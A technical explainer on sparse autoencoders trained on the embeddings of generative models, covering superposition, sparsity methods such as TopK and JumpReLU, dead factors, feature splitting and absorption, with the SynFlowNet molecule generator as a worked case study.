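# Sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of generative models: what the learned factors show and how to test whether they are real

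## What a factor dictionary is and what it would mean for a factor to be real

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal vectors of a larger one. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. A factor is one of these directions together with the amount of it present in each input. To interpret a factor, researchers collect the inputs on which it is large, look for what those inputs share, and attach a label such as "text in Arabic script" or "citations in scientific papers". They then tend to treat the labels as a description of what the larger network represents. The labels alone are not enough to support that step, partly because people mean several different things when they call a factor real.

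### Embeddings, neurons and superposition

The larger networks are generative models, which produce new items such as text, molecules, music or images. They work in layers. A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and computes a new list from the old one at every layer. The list at a given layer is called an embedding, or activation vector. An embedding of 256 numbers is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and any information that later layers get from that layer must be encoded in the point's position.

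The obvious way to read an embedding is one coordinate at a time. Researchers call the coordinates neurons when the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. A few neurons have a plain meaning, such as the curve detectors in some image classifiers, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and polysemanticity has at least three possible causes.

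A feature is something the model itself represents, which a factor may or may not capture. One mundane reason a neuron may respond to several features is rotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features in a plane, each aligned with one neuron's axis. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, although the features are still at right angles and no information has been lost. In many embeddings, nothing ties features to the axes, because one could rotate the coordinates and reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the model computes.

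Another cause is the training objective. Bricken and colleagues imagine one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The objective therefore favors the mixed neuron, even though the example has only one neuron and no crowding of directions.

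SAEs were motivated by superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than its embedding has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many overlapping features, because although a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, the number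 at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the toy results apply to real networks.

Three directions in two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism. Three arrows of length one, drawn from the origin of a plane 120 degrees apart, end at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). They stand for "in French", "about cooking" and "contains a date". A text that is French at strength 2 and has neither of the other properties gets the embedding (2, 0). The reading for each feature is the dot product of the embedding with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the coordinates pairwise and adding the results. The readings are 2 for French and −1 for each of the others. ReLU then sets negative readings to zero, which leaves 2, 0 and 0. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery in this arrangement is exact at any strength as long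 as only one feature is present. The first coordinate alone is polysemantic, because it is positive for French and negative for both cooking and dates.

The scheme becomes less accurate when more features are present. French and cooking together at strength 1 produce readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two features come back at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the embedding is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. For the same reason, adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the embedding, so "French 1, cooking 1, date 0" and "French 4, cooking 4, date 3" share one embedding. The only reason to choose the first description is a preference for few active features.

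### The assumption behind the method

An SAE builds in that preference. The method assumes that every embedding x is approximately a fixed offset plus a sum of a few directions with nonnegative coefficients:

x ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ are the same for all inputs, and n usually exceeds the number of dimensions. The coefficients c₁ to cₙ vary by input, are never negative, and are mostly zero. The SAE's encoder computes the coefficients from x, and its decoder stores the directions. Training brings the sum close to x while keeping most coefficients at zero.

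Each part of the assumption has some support. Sparsity is plausible because a corpus may touch on an enormous number of concepts while any one sentence involves only a handful. Nonnegative coefficients fit properties that are either absent or present to some degree. As evidence that features are directions, Elhage and colleagues cite the arithmetic of word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also argue that, because a layer consists mostly of linear maps, the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. As counterexamples, they construct nonlinear codes that a network could read only with several layers, but they expect such codes to be inefficient, though possible.

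The assumption has a stronger and a weaker form. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from the stronger one. They suppose that unknown "ground truth" directions generated the embeddings, and they want a dictionary that has an entry close to each of them. The weaker form requires only that the sum be close to x. A dictionary can meet this requirement even if no such directions generated the embeddings, so a good reconstruction does not establish that the true directions exist.

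There is also no settled definition of a feature, the thing a true direction would represent. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would admit "cat plus car" as readily as "cat". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a protein-folding model might represent a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but concede that it is slightly circular.

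### From photographs to language models

The method is older than the networks researchers now apply it to. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest and looked for 192 patterns whose weighted sums would reproduce the patches, minimising reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. The resulting patterns were mostly small oriented edges, much like those the cells respond to. Principal component analysis, the standard alternative, gives patterns that are not localised in this way. Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images composed from known parts, and it recovered the parts even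 when they overlapped. In a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions.

That dictionary was learned directly from photographs, without a trained model, so its edges reflected structure in the photographs themselves. A dictionary trained on a model's embeddings may likewise pick up structure in the data, and Bricken and colleagues warn that their own factors could in theory reflect the training data without being relevant to how the network functions.

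SAEs for images followed around 2011 to 2014, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the embeddings of a language model. After the toy models of 2022, the goal became to separate features in superposition. In Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made artificial embeddings from known directions and found that a one-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered them, contrary to some initial expectations. According to a replication post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the technique worked on simulated data but struggled on real networks, then showed promise on extremely small ones.

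Two papers applied the method to language models themselves in the autumn of 2023. In September, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with embeddings of 512 and 1,024 numbers. In October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 factors on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They chose the SAE over stronger algorithms because those might extract features from the embedding that the model itself cannot access.

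Others have since applied SAEs to much larger language models and to models of images and biology, with mixed success. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs have disappointed on tasks where the concept is known beforehand, such as detecting it in a text, and do better at finding concepts nobody had specified. This distinction seems right, but it makes interpretation more important. A researcher who finds an unexpected factor has to ask what kind of thing it is, without the labels that are available for checking a known concept.

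### Four claims in one word

Bricken and colleagues asked, without taking a side, whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". The question is hard to settle as it stands because "real" covers at least four claims: that the property is *readable* from the embedding, that the model *learned* it in training, that the individual direction is a *definite* unit that other analyses would also find, and that the model *uses* it to produce its output.

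A hypothetical example helps to distinguish these. Suppose a company trains a network to compose recipes. At each step, the network receives the ingredients so far and chooses the next one, and it earns a high reward when tasters like the finished dish. Researchers then train an SAE on the network's embeddings and find factors that they label "egg", "spring" and "low salt".

A probe is a simple supervised model that predicts a labelled property from the embedding. One such probe predicts perfectly whether a dish contains egg, but this doesn't show that the network learned anything about egg, because egg was already an entry in the input. A network with random weights would also carry that entry forward, in a scrambled form that a probe can unscramble. Sensible-looking factors aren't evidence of learning either. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports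 that SAEs earned similar interpretability scores whether the transformers they were trained on had random or trained weights.

Season, by contrast, depends on how ingredients combine, since tomatoes suggest July in a salad and February in a stew. Suppose probes can read season from the trained network but not from the untrained one, so the model learned it. Suppose also that the embeddings arrange recipes in a ring, from January round to December. A dictionary that uses four factors for the ring will cut it into quarters, one of which may look like spring. If the dictionary is retrained from a different random start, the cuts may fall six weeks later with an equally good reconstruction. The ring came from the model, but the "spring" factor is not definite, because its boundaries depend on how the dictionary was trained.

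A direction for low salt could be a learned, definite unit and still have no use. If most of the recipes early in training came from a hospital kitchen, the network might develop a direction that marks dishes low in salt. If the recipes then changed, later layers might stop using it. Every dictionary would still find the direction, whatever the dictionary's size or random start, but deleting it would not change the dishes the model composes.

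A later claim can be true, though, when an earlier one is false. The recipe model may well use the egg entry to determine whether to add flour, even though training did nothing to create that entry. It may also use the whole ring of seasons while no single factor on the ring is definite. Evidence that the model uses a factor therefore doesn't settle whether training created it.

How well a property can be read from an embedding also depends on the method used to read it. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear probe never explains more than half the variance of either. So a poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent.

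The same survey grades claims about features on six levels, which match these four only in part. The two lowest levels both concern readability. One requires that some decoder can extract the feature, and the other that a stated class of decoders can do so accurately. Identification, the recovery of the directions themselves, corresponds to definiteness. "Causal deployment", where an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, corresponds to use. Another level tests the dictionary as a whole by checking whether the model still behaves the same when reconstructions replace its embeddings. The highest level requires a feature-level account to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to. None of the six tests whether training put the feature there, which is a serious gap for a model whose input already describes each item in detail.

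### SynFlowNet

Researchers have tested the factors of one such model, the molecule generator SynFlowNet, against most of these claims. Programs that invent drug candidates often propose molecules that no laboratory can make. *SynFlowNet* (Cretu, Harris and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by assembling molecules from purchasable compounds through known reactions. The model starts with one compound, then repeatedly picks a reaction, and a second compound if the reaction needs one, until it selects the stop action. The standard setup has 10,000 building blocks from the supplier Enamine and 105 reaction templates. At each step, a graph transformer, a network that takes the molecule as atoms joined by bonds, computes an embedding, and small networks turn that embedding into probabilities for the next action. SynFlowNet is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, trained to generate each finished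 molecule with probability proportional to its reward, so that it samples many good molecules instead of settling on the single best. In the version used for the SAE work, the reward was QED, a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1 computed from simple properties such as weight and polarity.

Two design details affect what SynFlowNet can be said to have learned. The network receives each atom already labelled with its chemical element, much as the recipe model receives egg already labelled. The surrounding program also blocks any reaction whose template does not fit the current molecule, so part of the chemical competence in SynFlowNet's output comes from these rules rather than from the network's weights.

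The study of its factors appeared in November 2025 and was revised in August 2026. It covers 32,054 molecules, each with one embedding of 256 numbers. All the embeddings come from a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained weights) of a network with four layers and about 2.9 million parameters. About 91% of the molecules contain an aromatic ring and half contain a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine), but only 306 contain a urea group and 92 contain boron, so any finding about boron rests on few cases. The checkpoint no longer exists, so nobody can run that trained generator again to see how its molecules change when a factor does. The embeddings survive, so anyone can still train new dictionaries on them, and an untrained network of the same design is easy to build.

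## Training a sparse autoencoder on a model's embeddings

To train an SAE, researchers pick one layer of the generative model, run many inputs through the model, save the embeddings from that layer, and fit the SAE to them. The generative model does not change. Several choices affect which factors the SAE learns, and researchers make some of them before training starts.

### Collecting the embeddings

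A language model's early layers stay close to the input tokens, and its last layers mostly serve to predict the next token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) wanted a layer with many features that was not yet specialised for prediction, so they chose one three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and one five sixths of the way through GPT-4. According to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have studied the middle layers most and report the richest structure there. SynFlowNet has only four layers, and *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) uses the output of the last to study the model's factors. At any layer, an SAE describes the embedding but not the computation that produced it. To study the computation, researchers train a transcoder,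 a similar network that predicts the output of a model component from its input.

The next choice is whether to train the SAE on a vector for each part of the input or on one vector for the whole input. A language model computes a vector for each token, and the standard SAE that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* takes these vectors one at a time. A graph network such as SynFlowNet likewise computes a vector for each atom. These vectors can also be pooled, for example by averaging, into one for the whole text or molecule. A S and colleagues pooled over atoms. Some models output one vector per text by design, and *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies SAEs to these vectors, computed from the abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers.

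Pooling discards information about where a feature was. Suppose a chlorine direction has strength 4 on each chlorine atom and 0 on all others. Averaging over a molecule of 20 atoms with one chlorine gives a strength of 0.2. Two chlorines among 40 atoms also give 0.2, as would two atoms among 20 with strength 2 each. The number of occurrences, their strength and the size of the molecule therefore can't be separated using the average alone. Some information about arrangement survives, because the network's layers have already mixed each atom's embedding with those of other atoms.

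Pooling also makes sparsity a less plausible assumption. If each of 20 atoms has five active features, the molecule can have up to 100. Pooling leaves far fewer vectors to train on as well. SynFlowNet's molecules supply 32,054, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their largest GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. But a pooled factor has one value per molecule, so researchers can compare it directly with whole-molecule properties such as weight or QED score.

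Before training, researchers centre and scale the vectors. Centring subtracts a typical embedding, so the factors only have to describe how inputs differ from it. Scaling determines which errors matter most. Gao and colleagues rescaled every embedding to length one, which mainly reduces the weight of the first tokens in a text. A S and colleagues standardised the inputs, which usually means giving each coordinate a mean of zero and a variance of one. This keeps a few coordinates with large values from dominating the error, but it also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary and may be mostly noise.

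Finally, the researchers set some vectors aside for testing, because a large SAE could fit peculiarities of its training data. A S and colleagues held out 10%. They did not hold out whole scaffolds, the ring frameworks at the core of molecules, so a held-out molecule may closely resemble ones in the training set, which makes the check a weaker test of how the SAE handles new kinds of molecule.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

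Written out in full, the encoder's coefficients c and the decoder's reconstruction x̂ are

c = ReLU(W(x − b) + a)

x̂ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Here W is a table of weights with one row per factor, and subtracting the offset b centres the embeddings. For each factor, the encoder takes the dot product of the centred embedding with the factor's row and adds the factor's bias, which is its entry in a. The outcome is the factor's pre-activation, and ReLU turns the pre-activations into coefficients. The directions d₁ to dₙ are the columns of the decoder's weight table. In the original recipe, training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss

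‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

averaged over the training data. The first term is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. They would rather penalise L0, the number of active factors, but that number changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

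Training can lower the L1 penalty without making the SAE any sparser. Halving all the encoder's weights and biases while doubling the length of every decoder direction halves each coefficient but leaves the vector it adds unchanged. The reconstruction and the number of active factors stay the same, but the penalty halves. Repeating this could bring the penalty close to zero. Bricken and colleagues therefore held every direction at length one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. Gao and colleagues used no L1 penalty, so they did not have this problem, but they still kept the directions at length one because it slightly reduced the error. Unit length also makes coefficients comparable across factors, since a coefficient of 2 always adds a vector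 of length 2.

### Four ways to force sparsity

Even with unit-length directions, the L1 penalty distorts the coefficients. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single factor whose true strength is 1, with λ = 1. If the SAE gives the factor a coefficient c, the loss is (1 − c)² + c, which is smallest at c = ½. This error, called shrinkage, halves the factor's strength even though c = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. When the directions are at right angles, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from every coefficient and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero.

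Adjusting the strengths after training does not fully correct the errors caused by the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an L1-trained dictionary and refitted only the strengths of its factors. This recovered only a small part of the advantage of their Gated SAE, which computes whether a factor is active separately from how strong it is. The L1 penalty had apparently also made the learned directions worse for reconstruction.

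TopK removes the sparsity penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. The encoder instead enforces sparsity by keeping the k largest pre-activations for each input and setting the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced this rule for small images in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models.

A dictionary of four factors in two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. Let the directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₄ = (−0.8, 0.6), all of length one, and let the embedding after centring be (3, 1). Suppose that each row of the encoder starts out equal to the direction of its factor and that the biases are zero. The pre-activations are then

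- 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 for factor 1,
- 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for factor 2,
- 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 for factor 3,
- 3 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.6 = −1.8 for factor 4.

With k = 2, TopK keeps factors 1 and 3. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (4.56, 2.08). This overshoots the embedding by (1.56, 1.08), so the squared error is 1.56² + 1.08² = 3.6. Factor 1 alone would have given (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. The two-factor reconstruction is worse because d₁ and d₃ overlap, and the sum counts the overlap twice.

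Training can correct this by moving the encoder's rows away from the decoder's directions. If the row for factor 1 becomes (1, −0.75) and the row for factor 3 becomes (0, 1.25), the four pre-activations are 2.25, 1, 1.25 and −1.8. TopK still selects factors 1 and 3, and the reconstruction, 2.25d₁ + 1.25d₃, is exactly (3, 1). An exact reconstruction is easy here because two directions are enough to reach any point in a plane. With hundreds of dimensions and a few dozen active factors, some error normally remains.

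TopK gives every input the same number of factors, however simple or complex the input is. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this by keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs, so k is only the average number of factors per input. One of their dictionaries used a single factor on some tokens and more than 80 on others, with very few on the uninformative marker that opens a text. After training, they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold so that an input's coefficients don't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

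JumpReLU instead gives each factor its own threshold. Pre-activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why ordinary ReLU cannot do this. The pre-activation of an absent factor is often slightly positive, and ReLU lets it through. Lowering the factor's bias removes these small values but reduces the correct ones by the same amount. JumpReLU's training loss penalises L0 directly. For a single input, a tiny change in the threshold usually leaves L0 the same, so the slope is zero and can't guide training. The average L0 over many inputs does change smoothly, so the training method estimates the slope of that average from pre-activations very close to the threshold.

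The table applies each rule to the pre-activations of two invented molecules. It assumes a dictionary of four factors at right angles to each other and, for the L1 penalty, an encoder that finds the coefficients with the lowest loss.

| Rule | Molecule A | Molecule B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU without a penalty | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
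| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1, 1, 3.5, 0.3 | 5, 4, 0, 0.5 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

Only the L1 penalty changes the values it keeps. TopK can drop an activation of 3 in molecule A while keeping one of 0.4 in molecule B, which BatchTopK avoids. JumpReLU can keep an activation of 0.5 for one factor and drop one of 3 for another.

In comparisons at equal L0, the newer rules consistently reconstruct better than the L1 penalty, but which of them does best depends on the experiment. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as accurate as TopK and often slightly better. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. But when they put the reconstructions back into Gemma, JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less than BatchTopK did at every sparsity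 except the strictest. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) counts both BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

These differences may not matter much for interpretation. Barez and colleagues report that a better balance of sparsity and error doesn't reliably improve performance on later tasks. They also warn that two dictionaries trained with the same rule from different random seeds can differ more than two trained with different rules, and that few comparisons have accounted for this. The choice of rule has a clearer effect on tuning, since researchers have to try several values of λ to reach the L0 they want with L1 or JumpReLU, but can set L0 directly with TopK or BatchTopK.

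### Measuring the reconstruction

A squared error of 3.6 means little without knowing how large the embeddings are. Researchers therefore divide the total error by the error of the simplest possible guess, the mean embedding x̄:

normalised error = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The sums run over all held-out embeddings. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1. Explained variance is 1 minus the normalised error. If the offset in the worked example is the mean, guessing the mean gives an error of 3² + 1² = 10 on that embedding, so the untrained encoder's normalised error is 0.36. On the paper abstracts, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a normalised error of about 0.21 for a dictionary of 6,144 factors with 16 active at a time.

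Explained variance has the same form as the R² that Shi and colleagues use to score how well a decoder recovers a feature. Their R² compares the decoder's output with the feature's true values, which are known in a toy model. In a real network the true values are unknown, so an SAE's explained variance measures how well it reconstructs the embedding, not how well it recovers the features.

An average over all inputs can also hide a failure on rare ones. If an SAE lost a tenth of the variance in each of SynFlowNet's 92 molecules with boron, the normalised error would rise by only about 0.0003, assuming these molecules vary about as much as the others.

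L0, the average number of factors active per input, measures how sparse the code is. The dead fraction is the share of factors in the dictionary that are never active on the data examined.

Researchers who still have the generative model can also feed the reconstructions back into it. For language models, a common score is the loss recovered, which runs from 0%, when predictions are as bad as with embeddings of all zeros, to 100%, when they are as good as with the original embeddings. Gao and colleagues warn that this scale is too generous, because zeros make the predictions so bad that almost any reconstruction scores well. Their dictionary of 16 million factors scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. This check is impossible for SynFlowNet because its checkpoint is lost.

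### Dead factors

Dead factors waste part of the dictionary, and they tend to stay dead. Under TopK, the reconstruction error updates only the factors that the encoder selected, so a factor that is never among the k largest gets no update from it. Makhzani and Frey saw this when they trained with a small k on images of handwritten digits. In the first few passes through the data, some units each came to represent a group of similar images, and later passes reinforced those units and left the others unchanged. To prevent this, they started with k = 100 and lowered it gradually to 15 over the first half of training.

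The problem became more serious as dictionaries grew. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of factors died without countermeasures. With two remedies, only 7% were dead in their dictionary of 16 million. One remedy is to start training with each encoder row parallel to the direction of its factor, as in the worked example. The other is an auxiliary loss that trains dead factors to rebuild the part of the embedding that the active factors missed. Each step uses the dead factors with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. This loss adds about 10% to the computation needed for training.

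Resampling, an older remedy, replaces dead factors. In the version described in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the program draws a random input for each dead factor and subtracts the current dictionary's reconstruction from it. It scales the remainder to length one and uses it as the factor's new direction. It then sets the encoder row to a tenth of this direction and resets the bias to zero.

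Newer results confirm that the auxiliary loss makes a large difference. For the language model Qwen3-8B, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports almost no dead factors with the loss and between 61% and 83% without it, depending on the layer. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trains SAEs on embeddings of whole medical texts, reports that the loss cut dead factors from 29% to 0.4% in a dictionary of 9,216 factors trained on embeddings from Google's Gemini. The loss isn't always necessary, though. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the recipe for Gemma Scope's public JumpReLU dictionaries instead matches the encoder to the decoder at the start of training and gradually increases the sparsity penalty.

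The loss does not always prevent dead factors. On artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) still finds them in BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 15. These factors did activate occasionally, but too rarely to do so within the window the program checked. The fraction counted as dead therefore depends on how much data is checked. Gao and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens, whereas a study with a few thousand texts or molecules can check only that many. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

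### The SynFlowNet dictionaries

A S and colleagues trained two main autoencoders on the pooled SynFlowNet embeddings. The smaller one compresses the 256 numbers of each embedding into 128 factors. They trained it with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.01 for 200 passes through the data. On average, each factor exceeds 0.1 on 10.5% of the molecules, so about 13 of the 128 are active per molecule.

Unlike the SAEs described so far, this model has an encoder and decoder with two layers each and a ReLU in between, so a factor does not add a fixed direction to the reconstruction. Its effect depends on which other factors are active. The model also has only half as many factors as the embeddings have dimensions, so it could not list features in superposition separately, even if they existed. A S and colleagues therefore treat it as a summary of the embeddings' broad properties, similar to a sparse form of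 principal component analysis, and do not use it for claims about individual features.

For such claims they trained a dictionary of 1,024 factors, an expansion factor of 4. It follows the standard equations, with unit-length directions and BatchTopK at k = 64, and was trained only to minimise reconstruction error. They trained it for 50 passes in batches of 512 molecules and repeated the training from five random seeds. The normalised error on held-out molecules was 0.0015, which means an explained variance of about 99.85%, and it varied little between seeds. On average 0.64% of the factors (six or seven of the 1,024) were dead.

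They achieved this low fraction of dead factors by resampling. Every ten passes, starting at the twentieth, the program replaced factors that had been inactive for a whole pass, up to 2% of the dictionary at a time. An earlier internal analysis had found about 54% dead, and they attribute the improvement to applying resampling correctly. If the earlier dictionary was otherwise the same, that probably isn't the whole explanation. The 2% limit allows about 20 replacements per round, and 50 passes allow at most four rounds, so resampling could have revived only about 80 of the roughly 550 dead factors. Either other settings changed too, or the faulty resampling was itself causing factors to go dead.

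To judge the error of 0.0015, A S and colleagues also trained a baseline with 128 factors on the same molecules and seeds. This baseline is separate from the compressing autoencoder above and has a single linear layer each way and an L1 penalty. Its normalised error was 0.0026, about 1.75 times as high, with an average of 67.6 active factors. It has a similar L0 to the larger dictionary but differs in width and sparsity method, so its higher error could come from having fewer directions, from shrinkage, or from both. The baseline is also barely sparse, since more than half of its factors are active on a typical molecule, compared with 6% in the larger dictionary.

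The baseline's linear decoder has 128 directions, so its reconstructions span at most 128 dimensions, yet they capture 99.74% of the variance. Nearly all the variation among the embeddings therefore fits into half of their 256 dimensions. The larger dictionary captures about a tenth of a percentage point more, and it can use 64 directions for each molecule, a large number for vectors of this size. Its low error shows that it describes the embeddings accurately, but a dictionary could do that even if the embeddings held no more features than dimensions.

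## Choosing the dictionary size and the sparsity

A S and colleagues gave the SynFlowNet dictionary 1,024 factors and let an average of 64 be active per molecule. Other settings would also have reconstructed the embeddings well, but with a different list of factors. We can't choose between settings by reconstruction error alone, because it tends to keep falling as the dictionary grows or more factors are active per input. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, as Shi and colleagues report them, the error fell by about 16% with each doubling of the dictionary, towards a floor whose cause is still unknown. Size and sparsity also affect what the factors mean, and some of these effects are easy to mistake for facts about the model.

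### Splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad factor is often replaced by several narrow ones, which is called splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model, a smaller dictionary had a single factor for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger one had separate factors for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII text. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, finds splitting surprising at first sight, since one might expect the general factor to exist alongside the specific ones.

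Lowering L0 also makes factors more likely to split. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how dictionaries represent the first letter of a word. One dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B had one factor for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Sparser dictionaries had more such splits. These splits do little harm, because both factors are easy to find and have clear meanings.

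Other splits correspond to nothing in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed factors still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Makelov and colleagues also found that a two-valued property in GPT-2 small was spread over at least ten factors, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. A split is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents the narrower cases separately.

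Stricter sparsity can make factors broader when several related things occur together, as Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *HiPACE*. Suppose a text mentions k fruits, and the direction for each fruit is a shared "fruit" direction of length one plus an individual part of length α. If the loss adds a penalty λ for each active factor, using one factor per fruit gives a total penalty of λk and no error. Using only the shared direction gives a penalty of λ and a squared error of α²k. The shared direction gives the lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which equals 1 for two fruits and α² = 0.5. With a single fruit, the shared direction never gives the lower loss. Since a molecule may contain several related groups at once, a low L0 could merge factors in a pooled embedding that it would split in a token's embedding.

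### Absorption

After splitting, the resulting factors still activate where their labels suggest. Absorption is harder to notice, because a general factor remains in the dictionary but does not activate on some of the cases it should cover.

Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "the word *short*", both of length one and at right angles. Since *short* starts with S, b never occurs without a. The embedding of *short* is a + b, and the embedding of any other S-word is just a. Two dictionaries reconstruct both embeddings perfectly:

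| Embedding | Coefficients with {a, b} | L1 cost | Coefficients with {a, (a + b)/√2} | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (other S-words) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| a + b (*short*) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the second dictionary, in which the factor for "starts with S" does not activate on *short* because the factor for *short* has absorbed the S direction. An encoder can easily implement this. If its row for the first factor is a − b, the pre-activation is 1 on a and 1 − 1 = 0 on a + b. Without the rule that directions have length one, the second factor could be a + b, and the penalty would fall further, to 1. Absorption also reduces the number of active factors from two to one, which leaves room for another factor under TopK. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK dictionaries as well.

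The example depends on b never occurring alone. The second dictionary can't rebuild b without a present, because that would take a negative amount of a. When Chanin and colleagues let b occur alone 5% of the time in a toy model, they found only partial absorption. The factor for a still fired on a + b, but at about two thirds of its normal strength.

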